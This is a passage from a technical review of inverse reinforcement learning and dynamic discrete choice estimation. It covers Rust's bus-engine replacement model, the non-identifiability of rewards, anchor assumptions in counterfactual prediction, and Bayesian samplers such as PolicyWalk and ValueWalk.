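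The nested fixed point algorithm repeats this solution inside a search over the weights. Rust first estimated the probabilities of j by counting. For each pair of weights the outer search tries, the inner step solves for V and the probability of replacement at every mileage, which gives the likelihood of those weights. The search then moves to weights with a higher likelihood, and the inner step solves the problem again, until no change improves the fit. The result is the MAP estimate for an observer with a flat prior.

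Rust did this for a manager who looks ahead and for a myopic one with γ = 0, who counts only the current month. Standard errors are in brackets:

| Buses | γ | w_r | w_m | Monthly upkeep added per 5,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer | 0.9999 | 11.73 (2.60) | 0.0048 (0.0018) | $3.91 |
| Newer | 0 | 8.30 (1.04) | 0.110 (0.026) | $126 |
| 1975 model | 0.9999 | 10.08 (1.58) | 0.0023 (0.0006) | $1.71 |
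| 1975 model | 0 | 7.64 (0.72) | 0.072 (0.014) | $70 |

The dollar figures depend on the cost of a replacement, which Rust learned from Zurcher rather than from the choices. For the newer buses, that cost is $9,499, or 11.73 units of noise, so one unit is worth $810. Rust's article gives $3.75 for the first row, but multiplying out its estimates gives $3.91. At $3.91, a newer bus with 300,000 miles on its engine costs about $235 a month more to run than one with a fresh engine.

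The weights also suggest that Zurcher replaced the newer buses' engines sooner because he thought their upkeep rose more than twice as fast. The evidence for a difference is moderate. The two upkeep weights are only 1.3 standard errors apart, but giving each group of buses its own two weights improves Rust's likelihood for the replacement decisions by an amount that would arise about 1.4% of the time if the groups shared the same weights.

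The shocks, which represent influences Rust could not observe, have a standard deviation of 1.28 units, or about $1,040 for the newer buses. That is more than four times the extra upkeep at 300,000 miles. Mileage affected how likely a replacement was, but the exact month depended mostly on factors missing from his data.

### Did Zurcher look ahead?

A myopic manager replaces an engine only when this month's upkeep, including shocks, exceeds the whole cost of a replacement. If Zurcher were myopic, upkeep on the newer buses would have to reach about $7,500 a month at 300,000 miles to explain his decisions. A manager who looks ahead will replace an engine for a much smaller monthly saving because he expects it to continue for years.

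The forward-looking model also fitted better, making the observed record about 11 times as likely for the newer buses, 6.5 times for the 1975 model and 600 times when Rust pooled all the buses. The p-values are 0.03, 0.05 and 0.0004, respectively. The pooled ratio is the largest, but I trust it least because Rust's tests rejected the assumption that all the buses share the same parameters.

Ferrall (2023), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, repeated the analysis and found a rounding error in the original coding of mileage for the months when Zurcher replaced an engine. Correcting the error barely changed the cost weights, and the p-values became 0.03, 0.05 and 0.0003.

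A more serious weakness is that the test assumes upkeep rises linearly with mileage. When Rust let it follow a quadratic curve, the forward-looking model's advantage in the pooled data fell from a factor of 600 to a factor of 4. With a cubic curve, the myopic model fitted very slightly better. With a separate upkeep cost for every mileage step, the two models fitted identically, since either could then reproduce any pattern of replacement rates. An observer therefore cannot infer γ from choices alone without restricting the costs. Rust's better argument against myopia is that it implies implausibly high upkeep. Under any curve, a month's upkeep must reach thousands of dollars before a myopic manager is at all likely to replace an engine.

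High values of γ fit the data almost equally well. A monthly γ of 0.98, which discounts a cost a year away by more than a fifth, gave almost the same fit and weights as 0.9999. Lowering γ and raising w_r both make Zurcher wait longer before replacing an engine, so the observer can offset a lower γ with a lower w_r.

### What else Rust had to assume

The 8,156 decisions were too few to settle the shape of the upkeep curve. The quadratic form implied that replacements become rarer after 350,000 miles and the cubic that they become much more common after 300,000, and Rust's test could reject neither. So he asked Zurcher, as few observers can ask a chooser, which predicted replacement curve looked most like his own practice. Zurcher chose those from the linear and square-root forms, on which the chance of replacement levels off at 7 or 8% a month.

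To solve the inner problem, Rust also needed to know how fast Zurcher expected his buses to add miles. He assumed that Zurcher's expectations matched the frequencies in the records, an assumption economists call rational expectations. If Zurcher expected the buses to run more than they did, the same replacements would imply different weights. An observer who already knows the rewards can instead infer the beliefs from the choices. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis in which Anderson and colleagues (2025) took winning the game as the server's reward. They concluded that servers play suboptimally because their beliefs about their own serves are distorted.

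The Gumbel distribution is convenient because it gives the log-sum formula. Normally distributed shocks have no such formula, so the observer has to approximate the averages numerically. Rust also assumed that the shocks are independent from month to month, so a bus that ran badly in March is no more likely to run badly in April than any other bus with the same mileage. He tested this by checking whether last month's decision helped predict this month's. It did for the newer buses (p = 0.004) but not clearly for the 1975 model (p = 0.15). Rust suspected that the cause was lasting differences between individual buses, which his model leaves out.

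These assumptions matter most when predicting behaviour under new conditions. Rust computed how many engines Zurcher would replace at different prices for parts. The myopic and forward-looking models agree at the actual price of $4,343, since Rust fitted both to decisions made at about that price. The myopic model predicts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. Engine prices had barely changed during the study, so the records can't be used to test these predictions.

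### Estimating the choice probabilities first

Newton's method solves the inner problem in a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of states, and the nested algorithm repeats this for every trial pair of weights. In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, Hotz and Miller (1993) showed how to avoid most of this work. They proved that the chooser's probabilities of each action determine the differences between the values of those actions. An observer can therefore estimate the probabilities directly from the record and use them to calculate what the future was worth to the chooser.

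The bus problem shows how this works. The softmax rule can be rearranged as

V(m) = Q(m, replace) − log P(replace at m)

Once Zurcher takes an old engine out, its mileage no longer matters, so Q(m, replace) is the same for every m. The value of having one mileage rather than another then depends only on log P(replace), which the observer can estimate by counting. Putting this into the equations for the Q-values gives

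log [P(keep at m) / P(replace at m)] = w_r − w_m × m − γ × D

where D is the average of next month's log P(replace) if he keeps the engine, minus the same average if he replaces it. The observer computes D once, before the search begins. What remains is an ordinary softmax problem with two unknown weights, hardly different from the commuter's.

The formula also shows why the estimated upkeep weight depends so much on whether Zurcher looks ahead. Suppose he replaces 2% of engines a month at one mileage and 4% at a higher one, with the rate growing by the same percentage each month at both. The log-odds of keeping the engine fall by 0.71 between the two mileages. If he is myopic, monthly upkeep must rise by 0.71 to explain that fall. If γ is close to 1, D accounts for 0.69 of it, so upkeep needs to rise by only 0.02.

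Hotz and Miller used the method to study how married couples choose contraception, with data from the 1975 National Fertility Survey. There were so many possible family histories that the nested approach would have required too much computation. Sterilization, like a new engine, simplified the calculation. It ends the sequence of contraceptive decisions, so the value of what follows is easy to work out.

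The shortcut makes the estimates noisier. With sixty replacements spread over 90 mileage steps, many steps have none, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so an observer of Zurcher would have to smooth the frequencies before using them. Aguirregabiria and Mira proposed a remedy in 2002, the nested pseudo-likelihood method. It uses the first estimate of the weights to compute better choice probabilities, re-estimates the weights from those, and repeats. If the process converges, it gives the same weights that the nested fixed point algorithm finds from the choices.

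### Hidden reasons or deliberate randomness

In Rust's model, Zurcher never acts at random. Machine learning researchers arrived at the same equations by supposing that the agent does. They add a bonus to the reward at every step, equal to 1/β times the entropy of the policy. Entropy measures how unpredictable an action is:

H = −(sum over actions of π(a) × log π(a))

where π(a) is the probability of action a. It is 0 when the agent is certain to take one action and 0.69 when it chooses evenly between two. An agent that maximizes reward plus this bonus follows the softmax rule, and its values satisfy the soft Bellman equation. The bonus has a practical purpose in reinforcement learning, where a program that always takes the action it currently thinks best may never discover a better one. Maximum entropy IRL reached the same policy by looking for the least committed explanation of observed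 behaviour.

The two accounts agree because the bonus equals what the hidden shocks contribute on average. Suppose Zurcher has a 5% chance of replacing the engine on a newer bus in a given month. When he replaces it, the shock in favour of replacing is usually large, and with Gumbel shocks it averages −log 0.05, or 3.0 units ($2,430). When he keeps the engine, the shock in favour of keeping averages −log 0.95, or 0.05 units ($42). Weighting these averages by the probabilities of replacing and keeping gives 0.2 units, which is the entropy of a 5% chance.

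*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) showed that the estimators also match. If rewards are a weighted sum of features, the nested fixed point algorithm and maximum causal entropy IRL (the version for uncertain environments) adjust the weights by the same rule. Both compare each feature's total in the record with the total the model predicts, and stop when the totals are equal. For Zurcher, the features are the number of replacements and the mileage on the engines he kept.

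Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies, and the hidden-shock account is easily the more natural one for Zurcher, since a bus manager has many reasons to act this month rather than next. Odometer readings and replacement dates can't confirm that account, but a record of breakdowns and crowded service bays could help. If that account is right, Zurcher's decisions should become more predictable to an observer who sees his reasons, whereas an agent that randomizes on purpose would stay as unpredictable as before.

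A related choice concerns how the agent values its future. Soft Q-values come from the soft Bellman equation. Hard Q-values come from the ordinary Bellman equation, which replaces the log-sum with a maximum:

V(m) = the larger of Q(m, keep) and Q(m, replace)

With soft values, the option to replace an engine adds to V even in a month when Zurcher will probably keep it. At a 5% chance of replacement, V is higher than Q(m, keep) by 0.05 units, or $42, whereas the hard equation makes them equal. This gap is largest when several actions are about equally good (0.69/β for two equal actions), and it shrinks toward zero as β grows.

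An observer can also put hard Q-values into the softmax rule, as Ramachandran and Amir did in the first Bayesian version of IRL. This describes an agent who may make a mistake now but plans as though he will never make one again. Rawat and Rust consider this inconsistent as a model of hidden shocks, because a manager who receives such shocks every month would plan for future ones. The model makes more sense for an agent who doesn't foresee his own errors. The two kinds of Q-value generally imply different choice probabilities for the same weights, so an observer who assumes the wrong kind will tend to misestimate them.

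### Estimators for larger problems

Rust's model has one state variable. A model with ten, each divided into 90 steps, would have more states than any computer could list, so recent estimators approximate the values instead of solving for them exactly. Rawat and Rust describe several. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) keep Hotz and Miller's two stages but learn the future terms from observed moves between states, without a model of how the states change. GLADIUS, by Kang and colleagues (2025), trains one neural network to approximate the Q-values and another for the expected value of the next state. GLADIUS requires the observer to know the reward of one action in every state. Oğuz and Bray (2026) eliminate the inner solution and report speedups of up to a thousandfold.

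Methods that need no model of the environment still assume rational expectations, because they treat the recorded moves as the ones the chooser expected. Flexible methods also tend to lack standard errors like those in Rust's table. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) provides valid confidence intervals for quantities such as the value of a policy the chooser never followed, even when machine learning estimates the choice probabilities and the reward has no fixed formula. It still takes γ as known and sets the temperature to 1.

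## One agent in two environments: which rewards can be told apart

Rust estimated two unknown weights from 8,156 decisions. Suppose instead that an observer has an endless record of an agent's choices, and so knows the exact probability of every action in every state. The observer also knows β, γ and the transition probabilities, but assumes nothing about the form of the reward function, which may take a different value for each action in each state. Many reward functions still fit the record perfectly, and they can predict different behaviour when the environment changes.

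### What a perfect record leaves open

As Hotz and Miller showed, the probabilities of two actions a and b in the same state s reveal the difference between their Q-values:

log [π(a|s) / π(b|s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]

An agent's choice probabilities don't reveal the level of its Q-values. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out that with n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, one too few for each state.

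Let h be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward function r to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states that might come next. To see that behaviour stays the same, guess that the value of each state falls by h(s), so that V′ = V − h. Then

Q′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) + γE[V(s′) − h(s′)] = Q(s, a) − h(s)

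Every action in state s loses the same amount, so the softmax probabilities don't change. The log-sum formula also gives V′(s) = V(s) − h(s), which confirms the guess. Cao and colleagues prove that no other rewards fit. For any value function v that the observer cares to pick, exactly one reward function produces both v and the observed policy:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

If v is zero everywhere, the reward is just the logarithm of the policy. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits any behaviour perfectly. An agent with this reward would value all states equally, so it would have no reason to look ahead, but it would act exactly like the far-sighted agent in the record.

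### A bonus that stops cancelling

Suppose an agent can stay in its current state or move to the other of two states, A and B, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. Under the first reward function, every action earns 0, so the agent chooses each with probability 1/2. The second reward function adds the terms for h(A) = 0 and h(B) = 10. Moving from A to B then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, staying in B earns −1, and returning to A earns −10.

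The bonus doesn't change behaviour because the agent always loses it again later. If the agent moves to B and returns at the next step, it gains 9 and then loses 10, and that loss is worth 9 after discounting. If it stays in B forever, it loses 1 at every later step, and the discounted sum of those losses is also 9.

Now let the move from A to B fail half the time, leaving the agent in A. The second reward function still pays 9 for each attempt, but the average debt that comes with an attempt has fallen to 4.5. The other 4.5 is a real gain:

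| State and action | First reward | Second reward | Share of choices before, both rewards | Share after, first reward | Share after, second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 4% |
| A: move to B | 0 | 9 | 50% | 50% | 96% |
| B: stay | 0 | −1 | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| B: return to A | 0 | −10 | 50% | 50% | 94% |

With the second reward, the agent tries to reach B almost every time and, once there, hurries back to A to try again. The observer could not have predicted this using any record from the original environment.

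In reinforcement learning, h is called a shaping potential. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that adding such a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged in every environment, as long as the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches. The problem in the example arises because the reward is a function of the state and action only, which builds the old chance of success into the number 9. If the bonus depended on the state reached, a failed attempt would earn nothing and the average bonus would fall to 4.5, matching the debt.

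### Watching the agent in a second environment

The change that makes the prediction fail also lets the observer identify the agent's reward. Once the move becomes unreliable, an agent that tries for B half the time has the first reward, and one that tries for B 96% of the time has the second.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. An observer who sees softmax policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant. The proof uses their formula for r(s, a) twice. Let v₁ and v₂ be the unknown value functions in the two settings. Both versions of the formula must give the same reward, and setting them equal gives

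(1/β) log [π₁(a|s) / π₂(a|s)] = γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] − v₁(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)] + v₂(s)

The observer's only unknowns here are v₁ and v₂. Each action in each state gives one linear equation, so there are n × k equations in 2n unknowns. The settings are different enough if setting the left-hand side to zero leaves only solutions in which v₁ or v₂ is the same in every state. The equations then determine one value function up to a constant, and the formula converts it into the reward. If no solution exists, either the agent's reward differed between the settings or another assumption is false.

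A second discount factor is enough in the example with A and B, and in the problems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards that engineers often study. But if the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, neither a new discount factor nor new transition probabilities will help. The agent can't act on a preference for one state over another, so the observer can't infer it.

The supplement to *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests the theorem on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. Given the exact policy for γ = 0.95, a numerical search from six starting points reproduced the policy almost perfectly each time but found the wrong reward. With the policy for γ = 0.25 added, all six searches recovered the true reward up to a constant, apart from small numerical errors.

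Real observers have to estimate the policies, and estimation errors matter more when the two environments are similar. If the move to B failed 1% of the time instead of 50%, the uncancelled bonus would be only 0.09. The agent would then try for B 51.2% of the time with the second reward and 50% with the first, and an observer would need thousands of choices to tell the two rewards apart.

The theorem also requires the agent to know about the change. If an agent with the second reward hadn't noticed the failures, it would keep choosing at random, and the observer would wrongly conclude that it had the first reward.

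### What a deadline reveals

One environment can be enough to tell the two rewards apart if the agent that moves between A and B knows that it has a fixed number of steps and that nothing afterwards matters. With one step left in A, the agent would move to B 99.99% of the time under the second reward, because it would collect the 9 without the later penalty that offsets it. Under the first reward, it would still choose at random. The agent acts at the last step as though γ were zero, so a deadline helps distinguish the rewards much as a second discount factor would.

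*Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Shiragur and colleagues, 2021) studies when an agent's choices reveal its reward. It assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes and that the reward doesn't change as the deadline approaches. The softmax probability of a whole path is then proportional to the exponential of its total reward (for β = 1), so comparing the probabilities of two paths from the same starting point gives the difference between their total rewards. To split these totals into rewards for single actions, the observer needs paths that are varied enough.

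If the agent can get from any state and action to any other, the condition is that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every possible loop. If the agent had to switch between A and B at every step, every loop would have an even length. The agent would spend every second step in A whatever it did, so its choices could not show whether it preferred A to B. Adding a single option to stay put removes the problem, because staying put is a loop of length 1. Kim and colleagues therefore advise neuroscientists to let a mouse stay still in a maze if they want to infer what it values there. The deadline must also be far enough away. If the agent could be taking any action in any state after some number of steps, a deadline of twice that number is enough.

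Cao and colleagues extend the result to uncertain outcomes, provided the agent has enough distinct actions to influence which next state it reaches. Their version also allows the agent to care about its final state, but the observer must know how much. This condition is demanding for people, because their actions usually still have consequences after a deadline.

Assuming that the reward depends only on the state also narrows the possibilities. That would rule out the second reward in the example, which is 0 for staying in A and 9 for leaving. Rawat and Rust note that the assumption rarely suits economic applications, where actions such as replacing an engine have their own costs.

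### Anchor actions

Economists usually have one environment and no deadline, so they fill the gap by assumption. They choose an "anchor" action in each state and treat its reward as known, often as zero. This supplies exactly the one number per state that was missing. If a₀ is the anchor, the softmax rule gives

V(s) = r(s, a₀) − (1/β) log π(a₀|s) + γE[V(s′)]

where the average is over the states that may follow a₀. The values V are the only unknowns, so the observer can solve for them and then work out every other reward. Rust did something similar by giving replacement the same cost at every mileage.

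Some anchors are easy to believe, such as the assumption that a reader who abandons a story gets no further reward from it, which Lee and colleagues (2026) make in a study of serialized fiction described by Rawat and Rust. Van der Laan and colleagues show that the observer can use a known average reward over several actions in each state instead of the reward of a single action. Separate data on rewards might supply that average.

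A model with a false anchor still fits the record perfectly, so the fit doesn't reveal the error. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) illustrates the consequences this can have, using a firm that decides whether to enter or leave a market. The observer has to fix the entry cost, the running cost or the scrap value (what the firm recovers when it leaves), and researchers commonly set one of them to zero.

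The example with A and B shows the effect if A means being out of the market and B means being in it. Suppose the firm has a running cost of 1 per period and the observer assumes that it has none. To explain the same behaviour, the observer must add 9 to the entry cost and 10 to the scrap value:

| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 5 | 14 |
| Running cost per period | 1 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 2 | 12 |
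| Gain from entering and leaving one period later | −3.2 | −3.2 |
| The same, if a subsidy pays half the entry cost | −0.7 | +3.8 |

The two columns predict the same behaviour until the government introduces the subsidy. The estimated model then predicts that firms will repeatedly enter and leave to make money, while in the true model each round trip loses money. Setting the scrap value to zero can lead to worse predictions. If the true entry cost is 8 and the true scrap value is 10, the estimated entry cost is −1, and the estimated model predicts that a subsidy that halves this cost makes entry less attractive.

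Kalouptsidi and colleagues also checked an anchor against outside data. In an earlier study of American farmland, Scott had set some of the costs of switching a field between crops and other uses to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues added the resale prices of fields to the estimation, because these prices measure V, which choices leave open. If their assumptions about the land market hold, the prices are inconsistent with Scott's restrictions. The models with and without those restrictions predicted the same response of land use to a lasting change in crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertilizer tax would cause.

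### Predictions that need no anchor

The observer can predict the effects of some changes without choosing among the equivalent rewards. One such change is a fixed payment of $1,000 to each firm that enters, because adding the same amount to two equivalent rewards leaves them equivalent. Another is removing an action, because the bonuses still cancel for the remaining actions, though further conditions apply if some states disappear with the action. Predicting the effect of a percentage subsidy generally does require choosing a reward, because the subsidy scales the bonus on one action but not the matching debts. The same is true of predicting the effect of a change in the transition probabilities, or how one group would act with another group's costs.

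Restricting the form of the reward makes more predictions possible. For example, Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that the formulas researchers assumed determine most published forecasts of how people would respond to more volatile markets. The accuracy of these forecasts therefore depends on the accuracy of the formulas.

An observer who can predict an agent's behaviour can't always predict how well off the agent will be. But van der Laan and colleagues prove that, in the original environment and at the original γ, the observer can find the difference in value between any two policies by using the logarithm of the observed policy as the reward. This works because replacing the true reward with an equivalent one shifts the value of both policies by the same amount. The observer can therefore calculate how much the agent loses when an option disappears, measured in units of noise.

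Even when the observed choices don't determine a prediction, they may still limit its range. In the example, suppose the observer knows that staying in A has a reward of zero and that staying in B has a reward between −1 and 0. The predicted share of attempts to reach B, once half of them fail, must then lie between 50% and 96%. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, develop methods for calculating such bounds, which tighten as the researcher adds restrictions.

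### Decisions under uncertainty

So far, the agent has always known which state it was in. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) find that, for a simple kind of choice, an agent's preferences are easier to infer when it is unsure of the facts. For example, an emergency-room doctor must decide whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack. She can treat the patient needlessly or miss a heart attack, and the observer wants to know how she weighs these two errors. Only their relative weight affects her decisions, so Laidlaw and Russell give needless treatment a weight of c and a missed heart attack a weight of 1 − c.

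If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c). The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever q is at least c. A doctor who starts treating at 10% therefore considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment. If every case were clear-cut, with q equal to 0 or 1, doctors with any c between 0 and 1 would make identical decisions, so c could not be inferred from any number of them.

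The observer needs cases close to the doctor's threshold. Let p be the density of cases there, which is 1 if the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an estimate of c will be within ε of the truth, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ log(2/δ) / (pε)

decisions. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 74 decisions if the cases are evenly spread and 738 if they are a tenth as dense near the threshold. They also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

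Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, whereas averaging noisy measurements would take four times as many. This faster rate depends on the assumption that the doctor applies her threshold without noise. If she makes even one mistake in applying it, there may be no value of c that fits all her decisions.

If the observer knows that the doctor uses only some of her information, such as blood pressure and heart rate, the same formula holds with q replaced by a probability based on those measurements. If the observer doesn't know which information she ignores, c is still recoverable under a further technical condition, but halving a small error in the estimate takes about four times as many decisions. The observer can recover c because Laidlaw and Russell allow the doctor to make only certain kinds of mistakes. Without a restriction like this, an observer can't separate what a person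 wants from how badly she pursues it.

An observer could also test for unequal treatment by estimating c separately for patients with and without insurance. A difference would mean that the doctor weighs the two errors differently for the two groups.

This all assumes that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor judges them correctly from the information she uses. Suppose she wants to treat patients whose risk is at least 20%, but thinks every risk is twice what it is. She will start treating patients at a true risk of 10%, and the observer will conclude that she considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as needless treatment, when she considers it four times as bad.

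## Sampling the posterior: PolicyWalk and its successors

Many reward functions fit even an endless record of choices, and many more fit a real record of a few dozen. Bayesian IRL keeps every candidate and weights it by its posterior probability. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced this approach and PolicyWalk, an MCMC method that moves from one reward function to another. Such a walk is easiest to follow in the example of the commuter's two roads, because she has no later consequences to plan for.

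### One step of the walk

Take only the ten mornings when the toll road saved 10 minutes for $4, and suppose the commuter chose it seven times. The walk is currently at βw_t = 0.3 and βw_c = 0.5. The log-odds there are 1, so the softmax rule gives the toll road 73%, and the log-likelihood of the record is

7 × log 0.731 + 3 × log 0.269 = −6.13

The computer now proposes a nearby point, (0.3, 0.6). The log-odds fall to 0.6, the toll road's probability to 65% and the log-likelihood to −6.17. Under a flat prior, the posterior at the new point is exp(−6.17 + 6.13) = 0.96 times the posterior at the old one. Under the Metropolis rule, the walk always moves to a point with a higher posterior, and moves to one with a lower posterior with probability equal to this ratio, here 0.96. If it doesn't move, it counts the old point again.

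This rule produces the right proportions because it balances the moves between any two points. Suppose the walk visits the second point 96% as often as the first. It accepts every proposal to move from the second point to the first and 96% of the proposals to move from the first to the second, so it makes equally many moves in each direction and the proportions stay the same. The rule needs only the ratio of two posteriors, so the observer doesn't have to add up the posterior over all possible weights.

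Seven trips out of ten correspond to log-odds of 0.85. Every pair of weights with

10βw_t − 4βw_c = 0.85

therefore fits the record equally well. The pairs (0.1, 0.038), (0.3, 0.54) and (1, 2.29) all lie on this line, and they value a minute at $2.62, 56 cents and 44 cents. The posterior is a long ridge along the line, and the walk wanders up and down it. The resulting spread of samples is the honest answer, because ten choices at one toll can't reveal the value of a minute. The prior alone decides how much time the walk spends in each part of the ridge. If the prior is flat and has no limits, the ridge never ends and the walk never settles.

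Adding the ten mornings with a $2 toll, when nine of the ten trips were on the toll road, gives the ridge a peak where time is worth 53 cents a minute. The two weights are still strongly correlated near the peak, at about 0.97, so a sample with a high weight on time almost always has a high weight on money too.

### PolicyWalk

For decisions with later consequences, Ramachandran and Amir apply the softmax rule to hard Q-values instead of utilities. Unlike Ng and Russell's method, their method allows the demonstrator to make mistakes and does not require a record that covers every state.

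Ramachandran and Amir offer several priors. A uniform prior between −R_max and R_max suits an observer who knows nothing else about the rewards. A normal or Laplace distribution centred on zero suits problems in which most states matter little, and a U-shaped Beta distribution suits planning problems, in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones. For adventure games they use the Ising model from physics, which favours similar rewards in neighbouring states, since picking up the treasure should be worth about the same whether or not some distant door is locked.

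PolicyWalk moves on a grid of reward functions with spacing δ:

1. Start from a random reward function and compute its optimal policy.
2. Propose a neighbouring reward function on the grid.
3. Compute the Q-values of the current policy under the proposed rewards.
4. If some other action now beats the policy's action in any state, update the policy until it is optimal again.
5. Accept or reject the proposal by the Metropolis rule, then return to step 2.

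Steps 3 and 4 reduce the computation. For a fixed policy, the Q-values are weighted sums of the rewards, and solving one set of linear equations gives them all. Slightly raising the weight on money, for example, usually doesn't change the commuter's best policy for buying the monthly pass. When the best policy does change, it tends to change in only a few states, so the old policy is a good starting point for the update.

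Ramachandran and Amir tested PolicyWalk on random MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states and two imperfect agents. One used reinforcement learning but stopped before reaching the best policy, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. PolicyWalk's estimates were closer to the true rewards than those of Ng and Russell's algorithm, and the policies based on them lost less value. The comparison somewhat favored PolicyWalk, since Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes a perfect agent. In simulated adventure games, the Ising prior gave better estimates than the uniform and normal priors.

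Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, got poorer results from the method. In their random environments, its policies did not on average improve on the demonstrator's. The walk's starting point mattered most. The method made a small but consistent improvement when the walk started from Ng and Russell's solution, and generally did worse from other starting points.

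They also object to the likelihood. PolicyWalk compares reward functions using only the softmax numerators, treating the denominator as constant even though it also depends on the rewards. The commuter's ten trips took 330 minutes and cost $28, so the logarithms of the numerators sum to −330βw_t − 28βw_c, which is highest when both weights are zero. An observer who left out the denominator would conclude that she cares about neither time nor money, whichever roads she took. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis kept the whole formula and sampled β along with the rewards, which they confined to a fixed range so that β had a definite scale. Policies based on their samples scored higher than the demonstrator on the demonstrator's own rewards, because the policies were less noisy.

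### What the convergence proof covers

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior and N states, PolicyWalk comes within ε of the posterior after a number of steps proportional to N² log(1/ε). The proof requires the largest possible reward to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They consider this requirement harmless because dividing all rewards by a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

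It does change the softmax policy, however, unless β rises to compensate. With 100 states, γ = 0.9, β = 1 and rewards between −0.01 and 0.01, an agent with two actions would choose the better one at most 55% of the time. Raising β makes the agent more reliable, but the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with β. The theorem therefore guarantees fast convergence mainly when each choice carries little information, so that the posterior is nearly flat and easy to explore.

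### How to check a chain

Without a useful guarantee, the observer has to check each chain (the sequence of points that a walk visits). The basic test is to run several chains from widely separated starting points, discard the early part of each, and see whether the rest agree. This test is designed to catch the dependence on the starting point that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found. A common statistic, R-hat, compares the variation between chains with the variation within them and approaches 1 as the chains come to agree. Agreement doesn't prove that the chains have explored the whole posterior, because they may all have missed the same region.

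Successive samples also resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. If ρ_k is the correlation between samples k steps apart (the autocorrelation), the effective sample size of n samples is

n / (1 + 2 × the sum of all ρ_k)

When each sample has a correlation of 0.99 with the next and the correlation fades geometrically, 10,000 samples are worth about 50 independent ones.

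Ridges cause such correlations. Suppose the commuter had taken the toll road on 700 of 1,000 mornings instead of seven of ten. The ridge would be as long but much narrower, and the walk would accept the step from (0.3, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.6) only 1.5% of the time. The steps must be short to avoid frequent rejections, and a random walk needs about 100 times as many steps to travel ten times as far.

Sign symmetries are harder to deal with. Suppose the observer samples β separately from the weights and lets all of them take either sign. Then β = 1 with weights of 0.3 and 0.5 predicts the same choices as β = −1 with weights of −0.3 and −0.5. The second explanation describes a commuter who likes delays and tolls but tends to choose the road she likes less. To get from one explanation to the other in small steps, the walk must pass through a point where she chooses at random. This is easy with data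 from ten mornings, but with 1,000 the likelihood at that point is lower by a factor of about e^82, so the walk will stay on the side where it started. Requiring β to be positive removes this symmetry.

### Sampling Q-values instead of rewards

PolicyWalk's shortcut for updating the policy helps only in small problems. Chan and van der Schaar (2021) note in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that solving a larger problem once may require training a neural network for hours, and PolicyWalk has to do this thousands of times.

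ValueWalk, which Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed, reverses the calculation. It proposes Q-values and works out the rewards from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × (the average, over next states, of the highest Q-value there)

If an action has a Q-value of 9 and leads to a state whose best action has a Q-value of 10, then with γ = 0.9 its reward must be 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, which takes no planning to work out. The sampler uses the proposed Q-values in the softmax likelihood and the resulting rewards in the prior, with a correction for the change of variables. The formula also makes the slope of the posterior easy to calculate. ValueWalk uses this slope in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes distant points that are still likely.

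Bajgar and colleagues measured the seconds needed for one effective sample in grid-shaped environments:

| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, PolicyWalk would take almost three days to produce 1,000 effective samples, while ValueWalk would take 13 minutes. Better proposals account for a factor of about 13 in this speedup, and the switch to Q-values accounts for a further factor of 24. On the smallest grid, the two methods' posteriors did not differ significantly.

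The posterior for that grid also had a ridge. The demonstrator always headed for a corner where the episode ended. The corner's true reward was 10, but the samples included mildly negative values, because an agent will also try to end the episode quickly if every other state has a negative reward. The corner's reward could be negative only if the other rewards were too, a dependence that separate averages for each state would have hidden.

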